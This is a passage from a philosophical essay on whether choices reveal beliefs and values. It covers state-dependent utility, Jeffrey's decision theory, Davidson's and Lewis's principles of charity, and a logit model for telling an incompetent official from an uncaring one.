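The product of probability and utility is then unchanged in every state, so the new pair predicts the same choice between any two bets. The thrifty official's figures come from this formula, since 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. Economists call this ambiguity the problem of state-dependent utility, and even a complete record of the agent's bets doesn't resolve it.

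The bets also don't show which prizes keep their value whether or not the river floods. Suppose a load of building stone costs eleven times as much if the river floods as it does otherwise. If the misinformed official bets for money, she will appear to give the flood a probability of 1%. If she bets for stone, she will appear to give it 10%, and her answers will be consistent either way. An observer who assumes that money keeps its value will conclude that she has the wrong odds and cares about the town, while one who assumes that stone does will conclude that she has the right odds and thinks the town's ruin no worse than losing 91 loads of stone.

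The best-known example comes from a letter to Savage by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Mr Smith's wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four versions of Mr Smith. A sum of money $x$ is worth $x$ to all of them if she lives, but they differ in what it is worth to them if she dies.

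| Mr Smith as a widower | Worth of $x$ to him | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | Which events he thinks likelier depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | Her death is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated | The same for every $x$ | Her death has no chance at all |
| Downhearted | $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ | Her survival is likelier than her death |

The cautious, devastated and downhearted husbands all believe that she has an even chance of living. An observer who tries several prizes will see that the cautious husband's ranking of events changes with the prize. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5) than on the one-in-ten event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This violates one of Savage's axioms,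 which says that the ranking of events must not depend on the prize, and the ascetic violates another of the axioms.

The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, so an observer can't tell from their bets that anything is wrong. The downhearted husband appears to think survival twice as likely as death. Baccelli concludes that even an agent who passes all of Savage's tests reveals very little about its beliefs. The observer can conclude only that if the agent cares how a bet pays out in some event, it gives that event a probability above zero.

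Practical methods of measuring beliefs have the same weakness. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well, she must think the chance is about 82%. Researchers often pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, most commonly with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Under that scheme, if she valued money twice as much with him well and thought recovery and paralysis equally likely, she would expect to benefit most from reporting a two-thirds chance of recovery.

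Someone who only wants to predict which insurance she will buy can ignore this problem, because every version predicts the same purchases. The problem matters to someone who wants to rely on her opinion or predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer, and to the neighbour who wants to know whether the official is a knave.

Savage knew about the difficulty, but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested describing the outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". But his theorem requires preferences over every way of attaching outcomes to states. As Baccelli points out, with the fuller descriptions Mr Smith would have to consider an act that gives him $50 and a successful operation in the state where the operation fails.

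### Attempts at a repair

The economist Jacques Drèze began with an archer whose confidence in his own aim somebody wants to measure. If the archer stands to win $100 by missing, he may miss on purpose. Drèze used this kind of influence to learn about values. When an agent can make an event more or less likely, how hard it tries under different prizes shows something about how much it would value those prizes if the event happened. However, Mr Smith can't affect the operation, and Tsakas notes that the method doesn't work for events that have already happened.

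Another approach is to ask the agent about imaginary situations. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed axioms that yield both probabilities and utilities even when preferences depend on the state. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) showed that this system doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but that a system designed by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalised Karni and Schmeidler's system, which uses two sets of preferences.

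The thrifty official's ordinary bets show that a unit in the budget counts for 0.01 if the river rises and 0.99 if it doesn't. Each number is a probability multiplied by a utility. To separate the two, the observer asks her to rank lotteries over complete outcomes, such as "the river has risen and the budget is up by 50". The observer states the odds of each outcome, so her own beliefs about the river don't affect her answers. Her rankings show that she values a unit in a flood year at an eleventh of a unit in a dry one, which gives utilities of 0.1 and 1.1. Dividing the products by these utilities gives her probabilities, 0.1 that the river rises and 0.9 that it doesn't.

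The drawback is that nobody can observe the second set of preferences in her choices. She always acts on the beliefs she has, and never chooses between a world in which the flood is likely and one in which it isn't. Tsakas makes the same complaint about a proposal by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who let the agent compare lotteries in different states. Baccelli accepts this drawback, and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that can't be observed in choices. Even then, the devastated husband's answers would show that he doesn't care about money if his wife dies, rather than that he thinks she can't die. They wouldn't show how likely he thinks she is to survive.

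Tsakas returns to ordinary bets, but on a second event, a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial. His wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so money is worth the same to her in both cases and bets on the drug are safe. They reveal that she gives an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and 40% if he doesn't. Let $q$ be her overall probability that he recovers:

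$$0.8\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.5$$

This makes $q$ equal to 0.25. She therefore thinks the probability that he gets the drug and recovers is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for getting the placebo and recovering. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she thinks his chance of recovery without the drug is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. We can therefore use the trial to infer what she would have believed if nobody had mentioned a drug.

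The observer can't confirm from her bets that she has no stake in the drug itself, that the placebo wouldn't alter her estimate, or that she really believes the 50%. Tsakas acknowledges this but argues that such assumptions are easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care about her husband's health, because the observer can look for a proxy that suits the case.

For rare events, the method also requires very precise answers. Suppose the official knows that there is deep snow upstream in half of all winters, and thinks that 90% of floods follow such a winter. If she gives a flood a probability of 0.01, she would put the chance of deep snow before a year without a flood at 49.6%. If she gives it 0.1, she would put that chance at 45.6%. We would have to tell a fool from a knave by this difference of four percentage points. A misinformed official might also be wrong about the snow.

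### Preferences between pieces of news

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory without artificial gambles. In it, an agent ranks propositions by how welcome each would be as news, so an observer never has to ask about dry streets in a flooded town. But the observer also cannot attach prizes to events at will, which leaves more room for rival interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain that preferences in Jeffrey's theory generally determine only the products of probability and utility.

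The algebra shows how. Put utility on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true, and so is no news at all, has a utility of 0. For a suitable number $c$, replace the agent's probability $p$ and utility $u$ for every proposition $X$ with

$$p'(X) = p(X)\,\bigl(1 + c\,u(X)\bigr), \qquad u'(X) = \frac{u(X)}{1 + c\,u(X)}$$

Each proposition's probability times its utility is the same as before, the new probabilities still add up to 1, and the ranking of propositions doesn't change. Suppose the misinformed official gives a flood probability 0.01 and utility −990, and no flood probability 0.99 and utility 10. The gap between the utilities is 1,000 and their probability-weighted average is 0. With $c = -1/110$, a flood has probability 0.1 and utility −99, and no flood has probability 0.9 and utility 11. The gap is now 110, so the same preferences also fit an official who has the right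 odds but cares roughly a ninth as much whether it floods.

This substitution works only if the official can imagine nothing with a utility of 110 or more, because the formula would give such a prospect a probability of zero or less. More generally, a negative $c$ is possible only if the agent's utility has an upper limit, and a positive $c$ only if it has a lower one. An agent whose utility had neither limit would therefore have only one possible probability function. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such preferences, and say it would be odd if having beliefs required them. Some philosophers think unbounded utility is irrational because it leads to paradoxes about gambles of infinite value.

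Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that the ambiguity affects ordinary beliefs by imagining a woman named Karla and two propositions. The first is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and the second is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. Karla surely thinks one is more likely, but we may not be able to tell which from her preferences. Suppose she would particularly enjoy snow in London. She gives the London proposition a probability of 20% and a utility of 4, and the Copenhagen one 30% and 1. With $c = 1/4$, these become 40% and 2 for London and 37.5% and 0.8 for Copenhagen, which reverses the order of the probabilities.

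The example works only if she cares where it snows. If the two pieces of news were equally welcome, the formula would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so their order couldn't change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson state the ambiguity more broadly than this, but it is still wide, because in most pairs of propositions one is more welcome than the other.

### What the theorems can be asked to do

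Karla's case is part of an argument about whether someone who knew every physical fact about her, and nothing about her mind, could deduce what she believes and wants. The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson thought this possible, and both admired the representation theorem the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that every existing theorem either leaves the agent's attitudes underdetermined, assumes conditions that real agents don't meet, or requires information that the interpreter can't have.

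Jeffrey's theory has the first fault. Savage's avoids it by assuming that the agent has preferences over acts that give the same outcome whatever happens. Later work reduced the number of such acts to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two is too many. If Karla believes that a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must have a preference about some act that has the same result whether the meteorite does so or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. No experimenter can offer her that act, and she may have no opinion about it.

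Two extensions of Jeffrey's theory need information that the interpreter can't get. James Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, separate from its preferences, but these judgements are what the interpreter wanted to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. A waiter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but her choice doesn't reveal which conditional she prefers.

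Elliott replies that Lewis never expected preferences alone to determine an agent's beliefs and desires. A representation theorem's axioms are often much stronger than the decision theory itself, because they have to guarantee a unique answer. Bolker's theorem, for instance, requires preferences over uncountably many propositions, but someone with a short list of preferences can still conform to Jeffrey's theory. Since uniqueness takes such special conditions, Elliott concludes, contrary to the usual reading of these theorems, that even a perfectly rational agent's preferences don't generally determine its beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson acknowledge that the theorems' inventors weren't trying to interpret anybody, so the trilemma is no objection to decision theory as such.

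Elliott also doubts that an observer can read preferences directly from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, an experimenter might remove the option of changing lanes. But this may also change Karl's beliefs. If he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. A side bet might likewise change the beliefs of the official, who could well wonder what the person selling flood tickets knows about the river.

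On Elliott's reading of Lewis, the missing constraint is evidence. An interpreter should consider an agent's choices together with what it has seen and how it would have acted had it seen something else. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that nobody can use Karla's evidence without already knowing how she understands it and what she believed beforehand. Elliott replies that the interpreter can work out her experiences and beliefs together, because each limits what the other could be, and her behaviour limits both.

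Knowing what evidence the official had seen would help the town. If she had studied a century of records in which the river flooded one year in ten, a sensible estimate of the probability of a flood would be about 0.1. Since that probability times her weight on the town's loss is 10, the weight must be about 100, and she is a knave. If she had seen only a few dry years, 0.01 is a reasonable estimate, the weight is 1,000, and she is a fool. Either way, the town has to assume that she drew a sensible conclusion from what she read. An official who cared deeply about the town, but read the full century of records and still believed the probability was 0.01, would look like a knave.

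## Must an interpreter presume that others are reasonable?

The assumption that the official drew a sensible conclusion from her records is an instance of the principle of charity. An interpreter who follows this principle presumes that an agent is largely rational and that most of its beliefs are true. Most people know charity as advice about arguing fairly, but some philosophers hold that without it nobody could discover what an agent believes or wants, because there would be no beliefs or wants to discover. If they are right, at least one normative assumption is part of the idea of an agent, and an observer need not justify it separately.

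### From a name to a whole mind

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1958–59 and used it for the narrow purpose of working out whom a name refers to. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson proposed that "Caesar" refers to whoever makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true and Boadicea's real husband makes one, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

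In 1960 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended the principle from names to whole languages. He argued that a translator who finds the locals asserting obvious falsehoods should suspect a mistranslation before concluding that the locals are wrong. Donald Davidson built on this in his account of radical interpretation, which means working out from scratch both what a stranger's words mean and what the stranger believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe an apparent circle in this task, because the interpreter needs the beliefs to find the meanings and the meanings to find the beliefs. Davidson used charity to hold one fixed while working out the other.

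In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If he has good eyes and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently, because otherwise you would have to attribute a silly belief to him. With a complete stranger, Davidson thinks, the interpreter has to begin by assuming agreement on most things. The interpreter can later make exceptions for errors he can explain.

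### Why Davidson thought charity compulsory

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, compares ascribing beliefs to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Suppose somebody measures three rods and finds that the first is longer than the second, the second is longer than the third, and the third is longer than the first. We would suspect the test, or decide that the rods weren't rigid. We would be reluctant to give up the rule, because without it we couldn't assign lengths to anything. Davidson thinks a degree of consistency has the same role for beliefs and desires. Each belief gets its content from its place among the others, so too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about".

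An agent can be foolish about one thing only if it is sensible about many others. If the town accuses the official of underestimating the flood, it must assume she has many true beliefs about rivers, rain and walls. If she also thought that water was dry, that walls attracted rain and that the river was a kind of road, it would be hard to say that her mistake was about floods at all.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the agent's attitudes to be consistent with one another, and correspondence requires its beliefs to match the world as the interpreter sees it. Coherence is enough to rule out the official's mirror image, an official who wants a flood but always acts to prevent one. If an agent always acts against a supposed desire, Davidson's interpreter has no reason to call it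 a desire. But his argument concerns the bulk of an agent's attitudes, so an official who is right about almost everything but wrong about the flood passes the test as easily as one who is also right about the flood but doesn't care about the town.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation needs charity. He argues that if Davidson were right that nobody could be mistaken about nearly everything, sceptical worries about whether the external world or other minds exist would not arise. Since they do arise, McGinn concludes that Davidson is wrong. Davidson could accept that his view rules out these worries but deny that they arise, because he already held that universal error is unthinkable. The argument will therefore persuade only people who find radical scepticism intelligible.

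McGinn's alternative method matters more for the official. His interpreter first works out what a person perceives and only then ascribes beliefs and meanings. This drops the presumption that beliefs are true, but the interpreter still has to presume something about how people get from what they see to what they think. Elliott also doubts that an interpreter can work out what someone perceives entirely before ascribing beliefs. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but less so if it never leads to the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from someone who had seen one.

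### Believing well

An interpreter who ascribes as many true beliefs as possible will be unfair to people who have good reasons for being wrong. The misinformed official has seen only a few dry years and gives a flood a probability of 0.01. An interpreter who assumes she believes the true figure of 0.1 must attribute her refusal to her values, and will wrongly conclude that she is a knave rather than a fool.

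In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a remedy, the principle of humanity. The interpreter should assume that an agent's beliefs and desires connect with one another and with the world much as our own do, and should ascribe to the agent what we would think and want in the same place. With only the official's records to read, we too would have thought a flood unlikely. Siantonas (2023) surveys the history of charity in the first chapter of a doctoral thesis, and finds that most writers in the tradition accept some version of this idea and presume that people's beliefs are reasonable rather than that they are true.

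The American philosopher Daniel Dennett turned a similar presumption into a method of prediction called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. For example, a player who expects a chess program to make good moves will usually be right, without knowing anything about its code. But to explain a blunder, the player has to find out how the programmers built the program.

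The stance therefore works least well on fools, whose mistakes appear only as failed predictions. Anyone who uses it also needs a view of what the agent ought to want before predicting anything. An official in her position could plausibly want either a dry town or a promotion.

### Fit first, then humanity

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes and wants. Under one of his principles, Rationalization, the interpreter ascribes attitudes that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Under another, Charity, the interpreter ascribes the beliefs and desires Karl ought to have, given his life.

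Lewis suggested a more exact form of Charity. Some common method of learning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. Some common set of basic values should also lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his. These conditions need to hold only approximately, because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to distrust hasty generalisations or to like raw eel.

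Elliott thinks this paper has misled many readers, and reconstructs Lewis's considered theory from his later work and letters. On this reading the interpreter begins with principles of fit, which tie attitudes to evidence and behaviour. Let $P$ be the probabilities an agent starts with, $U$ its basic values, and $e$ any evidence it might receive. In simplified form, $P$ and $U$ fit the agent if, for every $e$, it would go on to choose the act $b$ that maximises

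$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid b, e)\,U(w)$$

where $w$ runs over all the ways the world might be. The words "for every $e$" do much of the work. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he would run if he saw one. In the same way, what the official would have done after reading different records counts as much as what she did.

Lewis nevertheless thought that fit would leave many interpretations possible. For example, an official might refuse a wall costing 20, whatever flood records she was shown, for either of two reasons. She might put a weight of only 15 on the town's loss, so that even a certain flood wouldn't justify the cost. Or she might put the full weight of 1,000 on it but be convinced that the chance of a flood is 0.01 every year, and dismiss any number of past floods as flukes. Her expected loss would then be 10, which is less than the cost of the wall.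 An observer could use side bets to tell the two explanations apart only by knowing which prizes keep their value in a flood.

Principles of humanity then choose among the interpretations that fit. Elliott finds three kinds in Lewis:

- **Basic desires.** Lewis thought "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", borrowing an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. People may want mud to make bricks, or to throw at somebody, but we could make no sense of a person who wanted a saucer of it for its own sake.
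- **Starting assumptions.** There are limits to what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and so to what a given experience could lead them to believe.
- **Contents.** Nobody expects emeralds to be "grue", meaning green if someone observes them before a certain date and otherwise blue. Nor does anybody have a basic desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they would like to live for an even number of weeks.

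Limits on contents also count against interpreting an official as wanting only to do, in every situation, exactly what she does there. But they don't settle whether the official who refuses every wall cares too little about her neighbours or clings to a comfortable belief. Both are ordinary human failings, and we can imagine a life that would lead to either.

Elliott emphasises that Lewis asked only for near-enough rationality. Everyone knows that people make mistakes, so an interpreter who finds a clever reason behind each of Karl's acts has misunderstood him. On this theory, the official who got her sum wrong is an ordinary person, and nobody has to invent odd desires to explain her mistake.

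### One refusal under two kinds of charity

Suppose the official has read the full century of records, which show a flood chance of about 0.1, and still declines to build the wall. As before, the wall costs 20 and the observer's weight on the town's loss is 1,000. Davidson wants a theory that makes a person consistent, mostly right about the facts and "a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. The town can't interpret the official as all three, because an official with the right beliefs and good values who acted consistently on them would build the wall.

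An observer who is charitable about her reasoning assumes that she learned from the records and calculated correctly. Since she declined, 0.1 times her weight on the town's loss must be less than 20, so the weight is below 200. The observer concludes that she is a knave, because she gives the town less than a fifth of the concern it deserves.

An observer who is charitable about her values assumes that she values the loss at the full 1,000. The observer must then regard her as a fool, because either she thinks the probability of a flood is below 0.02, less than a fifth of what her own records suggest, or she did the sum wrong.

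Both observers have followed the principle of charity, and they could also compromise. Let $x$ be the factor by which she understates the chance of a flood and $y$ the factor by which she undervalues the town. If her arithmetic is sound, her refusal shows only that

$$xy > 5$$

A probability of 0.04 and a weight of 450 would also fit her behaviour, since their product is 18, and would make her partly a fool and partly a knave. To choose among such accounts, the observer needs an exchange rate between faults of belief and faults of value. If doubling $x$ always counts slightly more against an account than doubling $y$, then in the best account the fault lies entirely in her values. A slight change in the rate moves it entirely to her beliefs. If each further doubling counts more than the last, the best account divides the fault between her beliefs and her values.

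Neither Davidson nor Lewis gives a rate. Davidson expected many theories of a person to strike more or less acceptable compromises, and thought there might be "no objective grounds for choice" between them.

### Can the standards of reason decide?

Buchanan and Dogramaci's *Representation and Rationality* presents a dilemma for the view that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes the agent most rational. The dilemma starts from a dispute about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one set of beliefs or sometimes permits several.

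If the evidence supports only one set of beliefs, the interpreter can ascribe exactly those beliefs to Karl. Whatever he does, some set of desires will make it the perfect thing to do. The interpreter can ascribe those desires too, and Karl then counts as perfectly rational. This works for almost anyone, so almost no one would count as a fool. Buchanan and Dogramaci consider this absurd. The observer reached the same result about the official by refusing to find any fault in her reasoning.

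If the evidence instead permits several sets of beliefs, the interpreter may be unable to tell which set the agent holds. Suppose Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl expects the next one to be green, while a cautious Karl thinks it might be blue. Both look for it, the bold one because he loves green emeralds and the cautious one partly because he would love a blue one. Buchanan and Dogramaci think the two could share all their evidence and all their dispositions to act. If so, nothing the interpreter is allowed to use would show which one Karl is.

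The British philosopher Robert Williams, who developed Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), has a partial answer. He distinguishes structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons. Pautz (2021), discussing the book, illustrates the difference with Sally, a prehistoric human without language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. A perverse interpreter could say that she believes there is a chunk of mud in front of her and wants to eat mud. Those attitudes fit both each other and her action. But what she sees gives her a reason to believe that a tomato is there and no reason to believe that mud is, so the perverse reading makes her less substantively rational.

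Williams's "bubble" interpretations are harder to dismiss. On these interpretations, Sally has ordinary beliefs about the only region she will ever interact with, but believes that nothing exists beyond it. Her acts make as much sense on this reading as on the normal one, since none of them depends on what lies outside the bubble. The appeal to substantive rationality rules these interpretations out too, because everything Sally has experienced gives her reason to think that the world continues beyond the bubble.

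None of Sally's neighbours would have considered the mud or void readings. Sensible townspeople do hold each of the two readings of the official, and it is much less clear that substantive rationality favours either. Buchanan and Dogramaci make a similar point about the emeralds, since rationality does not require anyone to prefer green to blue. They doubt that even the craving for mud is irrational, and they say that if a few such desires are, this would barely lower Karl's score. To explain how people can be as irrational as they are, the theory needs a long list of desires that are irrational whatever else one believes.

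Williams has suggested that rationality includes moral demands, which would lengthen the list. This would help the town, because an official who gives her neighbours' homes a fifth of the weight they deserve would then be less than fully rational. The interpreter could no longer avoid finding fault with her rationality by treating her as callous instead of bad at reasoning. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that morality has no bearing on emeralds. It does bear on flood walls, but the interpreter would still have to decide how much callousness counts against an interpretation compared with a bad inference.

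Elliott replies that Lewis never told anyone to maximise rationality. If the interpreter expects Karl to be only roughly rational, the interpretation can allow for some foolishness. But this looser standard also permits more interpretations, which makes the difficulty about the two Karls worse. Lewis had a separate answer to that difficulty, which involves looking at people other than Karl.

### A fool among her own kind

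In a postscript to his paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When this model's hardware is in a certain state, one of its registers contains the number 6099241494. Suppose one calculator is defective, and this state has different effects in it. Somebody who studied only that machine would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis thinks the machine still has the number in its register, because that is what the state amounts to in calculators of its kind.

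He proposed treating people in the same way. We should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for humans in general, even if another scheme would suit him better. Suppose that a certain brain state leads most people to protect their neighbours. The official is in that state, but a quirk in how she calculates costs keeps it from affecting her budgets. If we considered her alone, we would say that she doesn't care about the town, but under the scheme for humans in general she does care and is a fool. Another official could make all the same decisions without being in that state, and be a knave. The bold Karl and the cautious Karl may likewise differ in their inner states, even if they always act the same way.

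A drawback of the theory is that whether the official cares about the town depends partly on what goes on in other people's heads, although we tend to think of her feelings as hers alone. Lewis recognised this and called his view a compromise. He also allowed that people might differ so much from one another internally that the relevant kind contained only Karl, as he is and as he might have been. Comparing Karl with others would then be little help.

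### Whose standards?

Interpreters who rely on charity may merely be projecting their own values onto other people. Lewis raised this objection himself. When we ascribe to Karl the desires he ought to have, we rely on our own opinion of what those are. He replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

The retort is fair, but it doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a treasurer in the capital, who thinks that towns everywhere spend too much on walls, interprets the official charitably. He assumes that she gives the town's loss the same modest weight he does, 150, works out that 0.1 × 150 is less than 20, and concludes that she was right to decline. A resident assumes that she shares the resident's own weight of 1,000 and concludes that she is a fool. Neither considers that her values might differ from their own. Charitably assuming that others share one's values is a poor way to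 find knaves, because it rules them out from the start.

The principle of humanity reduces the problem because the interpreter has to consider the official's life. If she has spent twenty years winning praise for balanced budgets, the interpreter can easily understand how she came to care about thrift for its own sake. But to use the principle well, the interpreter has to know how particular lives shape people's values. Lewis conceded that we might not get this knowledge from common sense, and advised against applying his version of Charity too strictly.

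Davidson more boldly held that people can disagree about values, as about facts, only if they agree about much else, and that enlightened people who fully understood one another would come to agree. But the official and the residents might agree that food, shelter, honesty and dry beds are good, and still differ fivefold over how much it is worth spending to keep the beds dry. Their shared values make the disagreement intelligible but don't show that either side would give way.

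### Is there always an answer?

Suppose the town had all the evidence anyone could use, and two interpretations of the official were still tied. In his 1983 postscript, Lewis held that her attitudes would then be indeterminate wherever the two conflicted. We could ascribe to her only the attitudes that appear in both interpretations or, more daringly, all those that appear in either. Under the first policy, we could say that she preferred roads to a wall, but neither that she was a knave nor that she was a fool.

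Anti-realists about attitudes can make this seem natural. Elliott explains that Lewis thought of the contents of beliefs and desires as labels for keeping track of inner states, much as we use numbers for temperatures. Nobody asks whether a day is really 20 degrees or really 68, since Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of recording the same temperature. Lewis also thought that everyday psychology exists for everyday use, and that we shouldn't expect it to settle every strange case. The official who believes, because it suits her, that engineers exaggerate may be such a case, and there might be no answer to whether she really cares about the town.

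The comparison with temperature fails when somebody wants to act on the result. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes whether someone should wear a coat, but two interpretations of the official may lead to opposite conclusions about whether building the wall would serve her own aims, and so to different conclusions about how much she has to regret.

Lewis was a realist in holding that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause what people do, so two agents with identical behaviour can differ in what they want. Buchanan and Dogramaci go further. They think the connection between rationality and belief is merely contingent, so you could have your current attitudes even if other attitudes would fit your evidence and acts and make you far more rational. On this view, a tie between two interpretations may show only that charity was the wrong test. The correct interpretation would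 depend on some physical or functional fact that researchers would have to discover.

Pautz doubts that hidden wiring can matter so much. He imagines that your brain switches every hour between two very different architectures while your experiences and dispositions stay the same. You would notice nothing, and he finds it implausible that your beliefs would disappear and come back each time. He thinks the facts that mostly settle what someone believes and wants include conscious experience, imagery and inner speech as well as behaviour. The official has access to these inner facts about herself that her neighbours lack. If she lies awake picturing water in the lower streets, that is evidence that she cares about the town, even if her behaviour never shows it.

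Most of the ties that a town meets come from ignorance of such facts. It has seen a few decisions, and it knows little about what she would have done with other records or what she thinks about at night. There may well be a true answer that the town doesn't know, and in that case it makes sense to say that she is probably a fool. If a tie would remain even with all the facts, there is no true answer to be uncertain about, and a longer inquiry would not help. The town can't easily tell which situation it is in, because it would need nearly all the facts to do so.

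## Which observations separate mistakes from preferences?

The town needs far fewer facts than that to make progress, because some observations are much more informative than others. Suppose the official makes hundreds of small choices, each between two projects, and engineers can work out afterwards which project was better for the town. She picks the better one 60% of the time. She may be able but care little about the town, or she may care a great deal and be bad at comparing projects.

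### Two qualities in one number

In the usual model of noisy rationality, the probability that an agent picks the better of two options is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-bD}}$$

Here $D$ is how much more the agent values the better option than the worse one, and $b$ is the agent's competence, or how reliably that difference guides its choice. If $D$ or $b$ is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose each option. As their product grows, $P$ approaches 1. Economists call this the logit model and use it to study what people buy, and computer scientists use it in inverse reinforcement learning.

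Solving for the product gives

$$bD = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

For the official, the product of competence and concern is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and we can't learn anything more from her record. A competence of 2 and a concern of 0.2 would give roughly this product, and so would a competence of 0.2 and a concern of 2. Recording more decisions of the same kind would measure the product more exactly but wouldn't separate its two factors, just as varying the price of the wall couldn't separate the odds she gives a flood from the weight she puts on the town's loss.

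To separate $b$ from her concern for the town's projects, the town needs a benchmark, a set of choices where it already knows how much she cares. Choices about her own money may provide one. Suppose she also chooses many times between two savings accounts, one of which always pays her 1 more than the other. Since $D$ is 1 in these choices, the town can calculate $b$ from how often she picks the better account, then divide 0.41 by $b$ to find her concern for its projects.

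| Account choices she gets right | Competence, $b$ | Concern for the town's projects, $D$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.18 | Able but half-hearted |
| 55% | 0.2 | 2 | Caring but clumsy |

The half-hearted official cares less than a fifth as much about the better project as about 1 in her own pocket. She is a knave only if the town's projects deserve more concern than that. The clumsy official cares twice as much about the projects as about the 1, and without this extra concern she wouldn't even reach 60%.

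The clumsy official's values are much harder to measure. If she gets 55 out of 100 account choices right, her long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so she may have no competence at all, and the town can put no upper limit on how much she cares. Even after 1,000 choices the plausible range for $D$ is about 1.3 to 5. For the able official, 100 choices are enough to place it between about 0.13 and 0.24. (Both ranges treat the 60% as exact.)

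The method also assumes that skill carries over from accounts to projects. An official who understands interest rates may know little about drainage, in which case her $b$ is lower for projects than for accounts and she cares more than the table suggests. Differences in effort raise a similar problem. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that people may make apparent mistakes because they sensibly weigh the effort of learning against its likely benefit. If comparing two projects means reading a long engineering report and comparing two accounts takes a minute, the same person may make more errors about projects even if she is just as able and cares just as much.

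The stakes must also share a unit. The calculation gives only the ratio of how much she cares about the town to how much she cares about her own money. If she hardly notices whether she has 1 more or less, she will choose accounts almost at random and look clumsy, and the town will then overestimate how much she cares about it. Finally, she must not be choosing accounts badly on purpose to seem less able than she is.

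Perhaps the town could look for contradictions instead of using a benchmark. If someone with stable preferences picks A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one of those choices must be a mistake. Dembo, an economist, uses such inconsistencies to measure the error in a single person's choices. However, in the noisy model, an official who barely cares which project wins will contradict herself as often as one who cares but can't tell the projects apart. Dembo notes that methods for estimating preferences from noisy choices inevitably introduce further assumptions about those preferences.

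### Telling the agent the facts

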